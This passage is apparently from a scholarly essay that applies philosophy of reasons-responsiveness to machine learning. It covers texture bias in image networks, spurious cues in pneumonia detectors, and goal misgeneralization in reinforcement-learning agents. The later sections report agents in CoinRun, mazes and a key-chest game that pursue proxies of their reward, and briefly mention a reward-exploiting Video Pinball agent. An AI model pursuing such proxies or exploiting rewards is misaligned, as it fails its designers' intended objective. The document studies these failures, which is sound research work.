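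These figures don't fully support that conclusion, because the treatments differ in strength. The researchers measured that smoothing left about 52% of the texture in a picture, while the finer shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. Stronger smoothing might have reduced the networks' accuracy more. Smoothing also reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by about a fifth, compared with a fiftieth for people, so the network did rely on texture more than people do.

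The two papers also define texture and shape differently. Geirhos and colleagues count a crowd of bottles as a texture, although each bottle has a shape. Part of what they call texture may be what Burgert and colleagues call local shape. Both sets of results are consistent with a network that depends heavily on small-scale structure. Burgert and colleagues most clearly refute the claim that convolution makes this dependence unavoidable.

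Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) raise further problems with the original test in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. The shape share is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Many of the pictures are also hard to make out. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, people's answers scored 0.73 for naming the shape and only 0.29 for naming the texture. People may therefore have preferred shape partly because they couldn't identify the textures, which could also explain why people told to report the texture so often reported the shape.

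They also complain that grouping a network's answers into a few categories hides the labels it would otherwise have given. With this grouping, CNNs' answers matched the shape in 20% of the pictures and the texture in 30%, on average. With all 1,000 labels available, these figures fell to 4% and 21%. The grouping inflates both figures, but it cannot explain the texture preference, because texture's lead is larger without it.

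Kim and colleagues built a replacement with 6,000 pictures. It tests shape on ten categories with a distinctive form, such as clocks, and texture on ten with a distinctive surface, such as brain coral. The score depends on how high the network ranks the correct label among all labels. ResNet-50's texture preference, where 0.5 means no preference, is 0.49 on this test and 0.77 on the original pictures.

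This is good evidence that the network can use both cues when each is clear, but weaker evidence about which one it prefers, because the pictures present the cues separately instead of making them compete. A network that recognises clocks by their shape and coral by its texture might still classify the cat with elephant skin as an elephant. Kim and colleagues also chose categories that people and networks could easily recognise from the intended cue.

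### Whether preferring texture is a failure

An animal's outline and coat are evidence that it is a cat, but neither makes it one. A hairless cat is a cat without the coat, and a bronze statue of a cat has the outline but is not a cat. The style-transfer pictures therefore set one correlate against another and leave out the reason-giving fact. The researchers made the picture from a photograph of a cat, but this doesn't establish that it depicts a cat, because they also used a photograph of an elephant's skin and told their participants that no answer was wrong. So the shape share shows which kind of evidence prevails. A low share is a departure from human practice, but it doesn't by itself show a failure to track what is in the picture.

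The case for calling reliance on texture a failure depends on pictures that have a right answer. A sketch of a cat still depicts a cat and lacks only the texture that goes with cats in photographs, so a network that tracked the subject would give the same answer for both. The standard ResNet-50 in Hermann's experiments classified only 22.4% of sketches correctly, compared with 76.6% of photographs. Geirhos and colleagues add that rain, snow and noise easily disturb a texture but leave an object's shape relatively stable. If so, texture is less dependable evidence than shape when conditions differ from those in training.

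However, a preference for texture explains only part of the networks' trouble with sketches. In Hermann's table, adding colour changes, blur and noise raised accuracy on sketches by 7.4 percentage points. The later changes to training raised the shape share from 36.1% to 62.2%, but they raised accuracy on sketches by less than one point and lowered accuracy on photographs by almost five. This drop suggests that texture also helps networks recognise real objects.

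For some tasks, texture is better evidence than shape. Hermann and colleagues point out that ImageNet contains many dog breeds with similar shapes, which a network may have to tell apart by their coats. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on aerial and satellite images lost much more performance when the images were smoothed than networks trained on everyday photographs did. They suggest this is because surface patterns define many of the categories, such as fields and residential areas. A farmland classifier that relied on outlines, as people do when they recognize cats, would be less accurate.

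The stronger criticism of these networks is therefore that they recognize sketches and altered photographs poorly, whatever the cause. How much this matters depends partly on what people will use the networks for.

### What a system can do and what a test brings out

A system can also fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes this using a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when asked to use that knowledge. For example, babies stare longer at an object when psychologists show it floating without support, as if surprised. They drop their toys because they control their hands poorly, not because they know nothing about gravity.

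Sometimes a fairer test confirms the failure. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which makes it more likely that he lacked the ability to learn a language.

A network that must choose one label cannot answer "a cat with elephant skin". Firestone compares two people looking at Michelangelo's *David*, one of whom says "man" and the other "marble". Each would probably have given the other's answer second. He suggests comparing people's and networks' second and third choices as well. In the published example, this would not make ResNet-50's answers look more like people's, since its next choices after elephant were lemur and swan, not cat.

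Firestone explains the elephant answers by saying that the networks could have learned to use shape, but their training never required it. The experiments with repainted and distorted pictures support him. But those experiments retrained the networks, which produces a different mechanism. They therefore show what a network of that design can learn, without settling what the original network could already do.

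Hermann and colleagues came closer to answering that by leaving the trained weights unchanged. They gave the networks pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, then trained a simple classifier to identify the shape from the networks' internal activity. The classifier was correct 77.9% of the time for AlexNet and 66.2% for ResNet-50, compared with 6.25% by chance. In both networks, shape was harder to identify from the layers closer to the output.

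This loosely resembles what Fischer and Ravizza call receptivity without reactivity, because the network contains information about the shape but that information has little effect on its answers. The resemblance is only loose because the added classifier did some of the recognising. Shape information that never reaches the original network's answers is also of no use to someone who has to rely on those answers.

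Firestone recommends three ways to compare people and machines more fairly. Researchers can give machines human limitations, such as blurred vision, or give people the machine's limitations, such as a fixed list of labels. When neither is possible, they can adapt the task to each, as psychologists do when they reward rats with water and children with stickers.

A fair comparison of texture and shape would need cues that both people and networks can recognise in isolation, and a response format that does not hint at either cue. It would report how often answers match each cue, as well as the ratio between the two. To show anything about tracking reasons, it would also need pictures with a right answer.

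Others have made related recommendations. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, warn that researchers' human perspective can distort how they interpret results. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against judging machines by an exaggerated idea of what people can do. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* extends the concern to language models, citing evidence that incidental task demands can hide a model's abilities.

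People and networks sometimes perform differently even under fair conditions. Firestone describes an experiment in which nine CNNs had to judge whether two abstract shapes were the same or different. People find this trivial, and they and the networks had the same two answers to choose from. The networks easily learned other relations, such as whether one shape was inside another, but did little or no better than chance on this one.

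## Deciding when reliance on a correlate is a failure

The clouding that pneumonia produces on an X-ray is only a correlate of the disease, as a cat's outline is only a correlate of a cat. Other illnesses also cloud the lung, and pneumonia does not always show on an X-ray. No doctor or program detects the disease directly. Someone could therefore object that every system relies on correlates, and that a program that uses the hospital's marker does the same kind of thing as one that uses the clouding in the lung. If so, saying that the first program fails to track reasons only expresses a preference for some correlates over others.

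### The frog and the fly

Philosophers of mind have debated a similar problem using the example of a frog. Some cells in a frog's eye respond to small, dark, moving things, and the frog snaps at whatever triggers them. In a pond the trigger is usually a fly, but a frog will also snap at a small pellet.

Fred Dretske held that an internal state represents whatever evolution or learning has given it the function of indicating. But frogs caught flies by snapping at small dark things, so natural selection favoured responding to both. Jerry Fodor argued that selection therefore cannot determine which of them the frog's internal state represents. Ruth Millikan says it represents food, because snapping helped frogs only when it fed them. Karen Neander says it represents small dark moving things, because the frog's visual cells pick those out. A frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake on Millikan's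 view, but on Neander's it has correctly detected a small dark moving thing and had bad luck.

The meaning of an X-ray program's output is less doubtful, because the hospital's staff use "pneumonia" as the name of a disease. If the program answers "pneumonia" and the patient is healthy, the answer is wrong, whatever the program responded to. This settles what would make the answer correct, but the objection is about how the program reaches it.

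Dretske thought that a creature with several ways of detecting the same thing, and the ability to learn new ones, was in a better position than the frog. A doctor can detect pneumonia from an X-ray, the sound of the lungs or a laboratory test. These have little in common except the disease, so it is reasonable to say that the doctor's judgment tracks the disease rather than any one sign of it. Having several cues is not enough, though, because it also matters which cues they are. The Fisher vector classifier recognised horses by riders, hurdles and a copyright notice, and the link between these was the way people photograph horses.

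### What researchers mean by "spurious"

Machine-learning researchers call the cues a system should not use "spurious". In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, for example because it arose by chance or because some third thing causes both of the others. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, analysed 65 papers and found that researchers usually judge correlations by other standards. They identified four:

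- relevance, or whether the cue belongs to the task;
- generalizability, or whether the correlation holds in new data;
- human-likeness, or whether a person would use the cue;
- harmfulness, or whether using the cue does social or ethical harm.

A pneumonia detector that relied on the metal token could fail all four. Bell and Wang use this as one of their examples, although they make the common mistake about what the network that responded to the token was trained to do.

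Each standard also depends on a decision that the data alone can't determine. ImageNet has a category for the tench, a fish, and one of its pictures shows a person posing with a catch. The person counts as irrelevant because the labels include the fish but not the angler. No rule generalises to every possible dataset, so researchers have to say which new data matter, but Bell and Wang found that they rarely do. Human-likeness makes little sense as a standard when the aim is to do better than people.

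Relying on a correlate can cause harm even when the correlate meets the other standards. Online abuse often targets minority groups, so the mention of such a group is a stable and genuine sign of abuse. A filter that relies on it will also penalise harmless posts that mention the group.

The statistical definition of a spurious correlation is not enough to decide whether relying on a correlate is a failure either. The moon's phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, and neither causes the other, so their correlation is spurious by that definition. But Bell and Wang point out that a model could still predict the tides reasonably well from the moonlight.

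### Four marks of a legitimate cue

Most of these ideas, together with some from the law of evidence, come down to four proposed marks of a legitimate cue:

1. *Stability*: the cue accompanies the reason-giving fact in all the situations where people will use the system.
2. *Causation*: the fact causes the cue.
3. *Sensitivity*: the cue would have been absent if the fact had been absent.
4. *Endorsement*: the people responsible for the system could approve of its using the cue.

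| | Hospital marker | Chest drain | Animal texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stability** | Only where the same hospitals treat most of the cases | At every hospital, but not before treatment | In photographs, but not in sketches |
| **Causation** | No | Yes, through the doctor's treatment | Yes |
| **Sensitivity** | No | Usually | Usually |
| **Endorsement** | Hardly ever | For sorting old scans, but not for emergencies | For telling dog breeds apart in photographs, but not for sketches |

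The marks conflict most over the drain. Doctors insert a drain because a lung has collapsed, and without the collapse it would usually not be there, so it meets the causation and sensitivity marks. Yet a detector that relies on drains misses the patients who most need it, those who have not yet been treated. The two marks test only whether a drain's presence is good evidence of a collapse, which it is, and not whether its absence is evidence of a healthy lung. Nozick's fourth condition addresses absence, because it requires that if the lung had collapsed, the system would have reported it. So a detector may reasonably raise its score when it finds a drain, but it goes wrong if it treats a missing drain as evidence of a healthy lung.

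Testing whether a correlation is stable across situations reveals the problem with the drain only if the tester counts the time before treatment as a separate situation. Stability also depends on how people use the system. The link between asthma and surviving pneumonia could not be expected to hold if hospitals followed a proposal to send patients with asthma home because of it.

Endorsement gives a sensible result in every column, but mostly by relying on the other marks. For example, a hospital cannot decide whether to approve of a detector that uses drains without knowing when drains appear. Endorsement adds something the other marks do not when a cue is stable but people have good reason to reject it, as with the abuse filter.

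### Statistics about other patients

Relying on a hospital's rate of disease is harder to judge a failure than relying on its marker. According to the labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans and 1.2% of the NIH scans showed pneumonia, and a doctor who knew such figures should take them into account. If a certain kind of clouding is ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it, then by Bayes' rule, seeing it multiplies the odds of pneumonia by ten. The same clouding would then mean an 84% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai and an 11% chance at the NIH.

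But the rate describes the hospital's patients in general. It would be almost the same if this patient were healthy, so it fails on sensitivity, and this patient's illness plays almost no part in causing it.

Courts face a similar question. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, discuss a bus that causes harm. In one version, an eyewitness who is right about 70% of the time identifies it as a Blue Bus Company bus. In the other version, there is no witness, but the company owns about 70% of the buses in the area. Courts will accept the witness's evidence but typically won't hold the company liable based on market share alone, although the chance of a mistake is the same.

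Enoch and colleagues explain the difference between the witness's testimony and the market share by sensitivity. If another company's bus had caused the harm, the witness would probably not have named Blue Bus, but the market share would have been the same. They argue that saying the market share is not about this particular bus only renames the problem, since both kinds of evidence indicate something about the bus. The distinction also arises outside the law. Someone who holds a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance does not know, before seeing the result, that it has lost. Checking the numbers in the newspaper gives them that knowledge, even if the possibility of a misprint leaves exactly the same chance of having won.

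However, they deny that the law should value sensitivity for its own sake. They ask whether you would choose for your children a criminal justice system that convicts only on the better kind of evidence, or one that is less strict about the kind of evidence but convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism about knowledge.

They distrust statistics in court because of how convicting on them affects incentives. Suppose that 98% of the people at a stadium got in without paying, and that courts convict on this basis. If John attends, a court will convict him whether or not he buys a ticket, so the law gives him no reason to buy one.

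This argument does not apply to diagnosis, because how a detector will classify patients does not influence whether they get pneumonia. Where the incentives are missing, Enoch and colleagues see no practical reason to refuse statistical evidence, even if it cannot provide knowledge. By their reasoning, a hospital should let a detector use the rate of disease if this makes its diagnoses more accurate.

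A trained network carries over the pneumonia rates of the hospitals that supplied its training images, and these may be wrong for the hospital that uses it. Even a correct rate cannot help a doctor tell which of the hospital's patients are ill. The doctor also needs to know whether the detector has already adjusted for the rate. An NIH doctor who started from the detector's 11% and adjusted it again for the rarity of pneumonia would end up with about 0.15%. It would be safer for the detector to report how strongly the image indicates pneumonia and for the staff to supply the current local rate.

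### Gatecrashers and specialist hospitals

*Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law* (Blome-Tillmann) argues that neither sensitivity nor causation separates acceptable evidence from bare statistics. In one example, Sarah cannot afford a stadium ticket and usually watches the game in a pub. One Saturday she sees people gatecrashing and joins them. The evidence against her is a photograph of her in the stadium and the fact that 70% of the crowd did not pay. If she had not gatecrashed, she would have been in the pub and nobody would have sued her. A verdict against her is therefore sensitive, but the evidence is just as statistical as in John's case.

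In a second example, Hannah is the first to climb the fence, and the others copy her. Her offence then causes the statistics that the organisers use against her. This is a problem for the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's proposal that the fact at issue must cause the evidence for it.

A hospital marker could meet the same two criteria. Suppose ambulance crews take patients with pneumonia to one specialist hospital. A patient's scan then has that hospital's marker because he has pneumonia, and it would not have had the marker if he had been well. But a program that reads only the marker will report pneumonia in every patient there, including those the crews sent by mistake.

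The verdict on such cases depends on what the test holds fixed. Blome-Tillmann notes that if the court's method is to judge from a photograph of Sarah in the stadium, we should imagine her there with a ticket, and the court would still find against her. If its method is to judge from photographs of whoever attended, her absence makes a difference again, and it isn't obvious which description of the method is right. Someone testing a network can avoid this difficulty by deciding in advance to hold the hospital fixed and compare ill and healthy patients within it.

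Blome-Tillmann also observes that both marks rule out the evidence behind every mistaken verdict. An innocent man has no guilt that could have caused the testimony against him, so a court that convicts him on the word of an honest, careful witness would count as having used the wrong kind of evidence. Similarly, lung clouding would be an illegitimate cue in any patient whose clouding came from an illness other than the one being diagnosed. To be useful, the marks have to apply to a kind of cue over a range of cases, not to a single scan.

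In *Sensitivity, Safety, and the Law*, a reply to another critic, Enoch and Spectre accept that sensitivity has exceptions. One is Ernest Sosa's example of someone who drops a rubbish bag down a chute and believes that it has reached the basement. He would still believe this if the bag had snagged on the way, but his belief seems perfectly good because bags hardly ever snag. Enoch and Spectre claim only that sensitivity matters in central cases, and compare this with the claim that smoking causes cancer, which a single counterexample does not refute. Blome-Tillmann had anticipated this weaker claim and objected that Sarah's case is as central as John's. The weaker claim is enough for judging cues, because a tester can treat insensitivity as grounds for suspicion without treating it as proof of a fault.

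### Whether trust requires the right features

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that a model is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. On this account, to trust a model is to treat its output as sufficient for belief, and people should believe only what they know. Knowledge requires getting the right answer for the right reason. A viewer who mistakes last year's Wimbledon final for this year's doesn't know who won this year, even if the same player won both. Similarly, a model can be accurate without giving its users knowledge. For example, if 2% of patients have a disease, a program that never reports the disease is right 98% of the time.

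Vandenburgh replaces sensitivity with safety, which requires that the belief could not easily have been wrong. Under this condition, whether a model's outputs should be trusted can depend on where it is used, even if its weights stay the same. For example, positive results from a COVID-19 detector that mistakes SARS for COVID-19 may still provide knowledge at a hospital where SARS is very rare, but not at one where SARS is common. At the second hospital, even a patient with COVID-19 could easily have been one with SARS, and the detector would have given the same answer.

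Safety does not require that irrelevant features have no influence at all. Vandenburgh describes a model that has to report whether *x* is 0 or 1, and also receives an irrelevant input *y*, which is 0 or 1 as well. It calculates

*z* = *x* + 0.3*xy*

and answers 1 if *z* is greater than 0.5. When *x* is 0, *z* is 0. When *x* is 1, *z* is either 1 or 1.3. An explanation of the last case would show that *y* contributed to the result, but the model always answers correctly.

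Vandenburgh borrows the Blue Bus case, but Enoch and colleagues would probably resist the conclusion. If it is fetishism to prefer a court that knows over one that makes fewer mistakes, a patient should also prefer the detector that makes fewer mistakes, whatever features it uses. The disagreement matters less in practice than it seems to, because a hospital has to choose a detector before it knows how accurate the detector will be on future patients, and reliance on the right features is evidence that the accuracy will last. The argument also applies only to users who treat the output as settling the question. A doctor who takes the output as a prompt to look at the scan again does not need to know that it is correct.

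It can be difficult to say which features are the right ones. Grote, Genin and Sullivan point out in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that researchers often know too little about what causes what in their field. Outside the textbook cases of shortcut learning, they may be unable to tell whether relying on a statistical relationship makes a model more or less robust.

### Covarying with a reason without being moved by it

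If a program predicted the tides from the brightness of the night sky, its answers could match the tides month after month even though the tides had no influence on them. To show this, a tester would need something like a barrier that held back the sea while the moon kept its usual cycle. Similarly, if profit always led Kant's shopkeeper to the fair price, he would charge fair prices even though fairness had no influence on them.

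Conversely, a reason can lead to an action that would have happened without it. Harry Frankfurt imagined a man who acts for his own reasons while a bystander stands ready to make him do the same thing if he wavers. The bystander never has to intervene. A hospital could create the same situation with a rule that changes every negative result to "pneumonia" for patients over 80. If a detector finds pneumonia in an 81-year-old because of clouding in the lung, the rule does nothing, but the final answer would have been the same if the lung had been clear.

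Fischer and Ravizza deal with such cases by testing the man's own mechanism without the bystander. Sartorio, in *Causation and Free Will*, argues instead that only the actual causes of behaviour matter to freedom, so responsiveness to reasons must lie in those causes. On her view, they include both the presence and the absence of reasons. Someone who drinks coffee without being addicted does so partly because nobody has offered him £100 to abstain. A severe addict would drink it even if offered the money, so the absence of an offer is not a cause of her drinking it. If Sartorio is right, how a system would behave in conflict cases can be evidence of what causes its behaviour, but it is not what makes the system responsive to reasons.

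Moya Espí, in *Reasons sensitivity, causes and counterfactuals*, objects that it is highly contentious whether absences can be causes. He adds that if facts about what would have happened are not fundamental, actual causes do not seem to be fundamental either. The first objection has less force for a network, because a missing marker is a patch of ordinary pixels, which the network processes like any others. The second is harder to avoid, because to say that the patch made a difference, a tester has to compare the scan with something else, such as the same scan with a marker, and that comparison is about what would have happened.

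*Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* (2022) defends the counterfactual theory against Sartorio's challenge that a capacity the agent did not exercise seems to explain nothing about what she did. It draws on David Lewis's idea that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. What an agent would have done in other circumstances can give such information without being one of the causes. For example, learning that a detector would have output "healthy" had the lungs been clear tells us something about what led it to output "pneumonia".

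The two views differ most for someone testing a network when an answer has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose a detector reports pneumonia whenever it finds either clouding or the hospital's marker. On a scan with both, erasing only the marker or only the clouding doesn't change the answer, so single edits suggest that the answer depends on neither. A tester who followed Sartorio would trace the calculation for that scan and find that both contributed. A counterfactual theorist would look at all four cells of the table used for Clever Hans, where *a*, *b* and *c* are 1 and *d* is 0 for this detector. Its sensitivity to the marker is therefore 0 in patients with pneumonia and 1 in patients without it. To find this by editing images, the tester has to add the marker to scans of healthy lungs as well as remove it from scans of diseased ones.

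## Moving the goal: agents trained on CoinRun and similar games

Testing an X-ray detector requires scans that show the disease without its usual correlates, or the correlates without the disease, and these can be hard to find or make. In a computer game, a tester can move the object that the agent is supposed to reach. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left end of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and scores only by touching a coin.

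The researchers trained the agent by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and training makes those that lead to reward more likely. The agent received 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In all 100,000 training levels the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. The researchers then put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the hazards competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

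The reason-giving fact here is the location of the coin, since it makes one route better than another. The right-hand end of the level is only a correlate, but when the coin was elsewhere, the agent still went to the right-hand end. Unlike the Video Pinball agent, which scored highly on its designers' reward without using the flippers, this agent scored badly on the reward its designers had set.

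The agent does respond to many other facts. An enemy ahead is a reason to jump, and the agent jumps. But an enemy is worth avoiding only because hitting it would stop the agent from getting the coin. So the agent responds to facts about how to get through the level, but not to the coin's location, which is what made getting through the level worthwhile in training.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the problem, and larger shares reduced it further. Networks of this kind can therefore learn to pursue the coin, but the original agent didn't need to, because going right had always earned the full reward.

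### Coins collected by accident

An agent that ignores the coin will still collect some coins, because its path to the right often crosses them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 50,000 test levels, and their standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. This figure alone therefore doesn't show that the agent had half learned to pursue coins.

Armstrong and colleagues therefore compared the trained agent with a rule that ignores the screen and picks at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down. This rule got the coin in 55.50% of levels, only 3.63 percentage points fewer than the trained agent. The gap is too large to be a fluke over so many levels, but they think it plausible that the agent gained it by avoiding monsters and lava and by not getting stuck. When they watched the agent play, they saw it jump up and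 down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

A test score means little unless we know what a system that ignores the reason-giving fact would score. This was also true of the pneumonia detectors, since a rule that ignored the image got a high AUC too.

The choice of baseline matters too. A rule that always runs right dies more often than the trained agent, so comparing the two confuses skill at surviving with pursuit of the coin. A better baseline would have the same skill as the agent but be unable to see the coin. Langosco and colleagues came closer by measuring how often the agent would have touched an invisible coin. Even the agent trained only with coins at the end missed the coin less often than this baseline predicted. The coin may therefore have had a small influence on its path, although they describe the agent as generally ignoring it completely.

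Armstrong and colleagues ran the comparison to evaluate their own remedy, ACE. Their agent first explored 50 of the new levels without receiving reward. ACE then produced two hypotheses about what the reward had been for, in effect reaching the right-hand end and reaching the coin. A person could pick the right hypothesis after seeing one typical picture of each, and the agent then trained on it for another 100,000 steps. It got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for a version that pursued both hypotheses equally, without a human choice.

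The first version beats the blind rule by 16.2 points, more than four times the standard agent's margin. But ACE is a proprietary method from the company Aligned AI, and the paper does not explain how ACE generates its hypotheses, so other researchers cannot repeat the result from the description. The ACE agent, unlike the standard agent, also had experience of levels with moved coins.

### The actor and the critic

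The CoinRun agent has an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates the value of the current situation, meaning how much reward is likely to follow from it. During training, the critic's estimates help determine which of the actor's moves become more likely.

Langosco and colleagues tested what the critic had learned by giving it 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Heatmaps of the critic's estimates highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

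They then changed the end wall so that the agent could walk through it. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had always been in training. If the actor had learned to seek positions with high estimates, it would have stopped there or come back, but it kept moving right, through the wall, in all 114 trials. The actor and the critic had therefore picked up different correlates of the coin, which were moving right for the actor and being near the wall for the critic.

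One might match the critic to what Fischer and Ravizza call receptivity, the capacity to recognize reasons, and the actor to what they call reactivity, the capacity to act on them. An agent that walks through a wall its critic values would then resemble a person who sees what she should do but doesn't do it.

The match doesn't work, because the critic guides only the training. Afterwards the actor chooses every move by itself, and deleting the critic would not change how the agent plays. Fischer and Ravizza's test concerns the mechanism that produces the behaviour, and the critic is no longer part of it. The critic's misjudgment may explain how the agent came to have a bad habit, but it does not show what the agent detects when it plays.

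The critic's estimates provide a little indirect evidence about the actor, because both parts of this agent use the same convolutional layers to process the image. If those layers had discarded information about the coin, neither part could respond to it. But the layers might also contain information about the coin that neither part uses, so finding out whether the agent registers the coin requires looking inside the network.

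### What the agents register

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found incidental evidence on this question in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They wanted a CoinRun agent to hand over control to an expert, a second agent trained on randomly placed coins, in unfamiliar situations. They first had the agent request help when its choice of move was uncertain. It did so mostly after reaching the right-hand wall and finding no coin there, and rarely when it met a coin in the middle of a level. Requesting help at random moments worked better.

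They then trained two helper programs on the test levels to decide at each step whether the agent or the expert should choose the move. The first, which received the game screen as input, chose the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second, which received only the activity in the agent's second-to-last layer, chose the expert 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, mostly near ledges, where the expert's jumps often happened to lead to a coin.

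Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state probably does not represent the coin. If so, the agent fails on receptivity, because it does not register the fact that gives it a reason to act. But the evidence is indirect. Asking near ledges worked well, so the second helper may have had little need to look for coins. A network's second-to-last layer also tends to keep the information used to choose a move, so earlier layers could still contain information about the coin. A more direct test would train a simple classifier to find the coin from each layer's activity, as Hermann and colleagues did for shape in image models.

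The evidence is better for an agent that searches mazes for cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained one version with the cheese always in the top right corner, and it still went to the corner when they moved the cheese. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied another version, trained with the cheese anywhere in the five-by-five area at the top right. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes in which it had to choose at some junction between the cheese and the corner, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

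In 82.4% of mazes, a formula using only three distances, including the distance from the junction to the cheese, correctly predicted whether the agent would go to the cheese. The agent was more likely to go there when the cheese was close in a straight line, even after accounting for the number of steps needed to reach it.

About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128, whose activity followed the cheese around the maze. Each channel is a grid that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. To check that the channels affected the agent's choices, they replaced the activity in them with activity recorded in a different maze:

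- When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the agent's most likely move at the junction changed in 11% of cases.
- When the cheese was in a different place, it changed in 40%.

The channels therefore influence the agent's moves, mainly by carrying the location of the cheese. Raising just one of the 32,768 activity values at this stage often drew the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. This did not work for every location, and the agent sometimes ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than any of these edits, so the network probably also tracks the cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

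So this agent can register where the cheese is and still walk past it.

### Whether reactivity is all of a piece

Fischer and Ravizza claim that a mechanism able to react to one reason can react to any reason it recognises. The CoinRun agent reacts to enemies and not to coins, but this is a counterexample only if the agent recognises the coin as a reason. If Trinh and colleagues are right that the coin leaves no trace in the agent's internal state, the agent does not recognise it, just as Tony could not see one person's pain as a reason.

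The maze agent is a harder case. With the same weights, it goes to the cheese in most mazes but not in others, although channels in its network track the cheese's position in both. This looks like a mechanism that responds to one kind of reason in some places but not in others.

A defender could reply that locating the cheese is not the same as recognising it as a sufficient reason to go there. The agent may represent distant cheese only as an object at some location, in which case the failure would again be one of receptivity. These experiments don't rule this out, because no one has found a part of the network that represents whether the cheese is worth going to, as distinct from where it is and which way the agent will move. The critic is the natural place to look for such an estimate, but it has no effect on the agent's moves during play.

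The claim that reactivity is all of a piece is about people, who may differ from networks in this respect, so anyone who applies the theory to a trained agent should not assume it. The maze agent had already gone to the cheese thousands of times, but this did not guarantee that it would do so in the next maze.

### A goal or a habit

The CoinRun agent may have no goal at all, rather than the wrong one. It may only have a habit of pressing "right" and jumping when something is in the way. The success of the blind rule gives this reading some support, since a program with no goal collected nearly as many coins. The permeable wall doesn't settle the question, because an agent with the goal of getting as far right as possible and an agent that just keeps pressing "right" would both walk through it.

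Habit is a less plausible explanation for the agent's behavior in the mazes. Each maze has a different layout, and the route to the top right corner often leads away from it for a while, so a fixed habit of moving up and right would not solve them.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect keys and open chests. Each chest used up one key, and only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting another key nearly always let the agent open another chest. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

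Unlike the right-hand end of a CoinRun level, a key helps the agent get the reward. It is a reason to make a detour only as long as there is a chest left for it to open. The agent continued to respond to keys even when there were no chests left for them to open.

Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test to separate goals from habits, based on earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others. It compares two explanations of the path that a program takes. One treats the program as an "agent" pursuing some reward *R*, and the other treats it as a "device" *d* that follows fixed responses to what is in front of it:

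*p*(path | agent) = Σ *p*(path | *R*) *p*(*R*)

*p*(path | device) = Σ *p*(path | *d*) *p*(*d*)

Each sum covers all the rewards or devices under consideration, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand. Under the formal definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when a program earns little reward in the new setting and its path is more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation.

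The researchers tried this on a 20-by-20 grid. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path | As an agent | As a device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random until it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
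| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test sorts these paths as one would hope, but it does not settle the question about CoinRun. The researchers generated the paths with a script, not a trained network, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. The outcome also depends on which devices the test allows. Here a device could detect only the type of square directly ahead, which excluded habits such as "from this square, step up". With a richer set of devices, a program that always walks to the same place might well count as a device.

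The agent fails to track the reason whether it has a goal or only a habit, because tracking requires its moves to change when the coin moves, and they hardly do. If it has only a habit, *goal misgeneralization* might be the wrong name for this failure.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses a similar test, defining intention by whether an agent would change its behaviour if it were going to get an outcome anyway. The standard CoinRun agent does not adapt when the coin is guaranteed, so by this definition it never intended to get the coin. An agent trained on coins in many places stops heading for the end of the level if the coin is right in front of it, so it counts as intending to get the coin. The definition assumes that the observer and the agent have the same causal model of the game, which is a strong assumption about a network, but applying it does not require finding a goal inside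 the agent.

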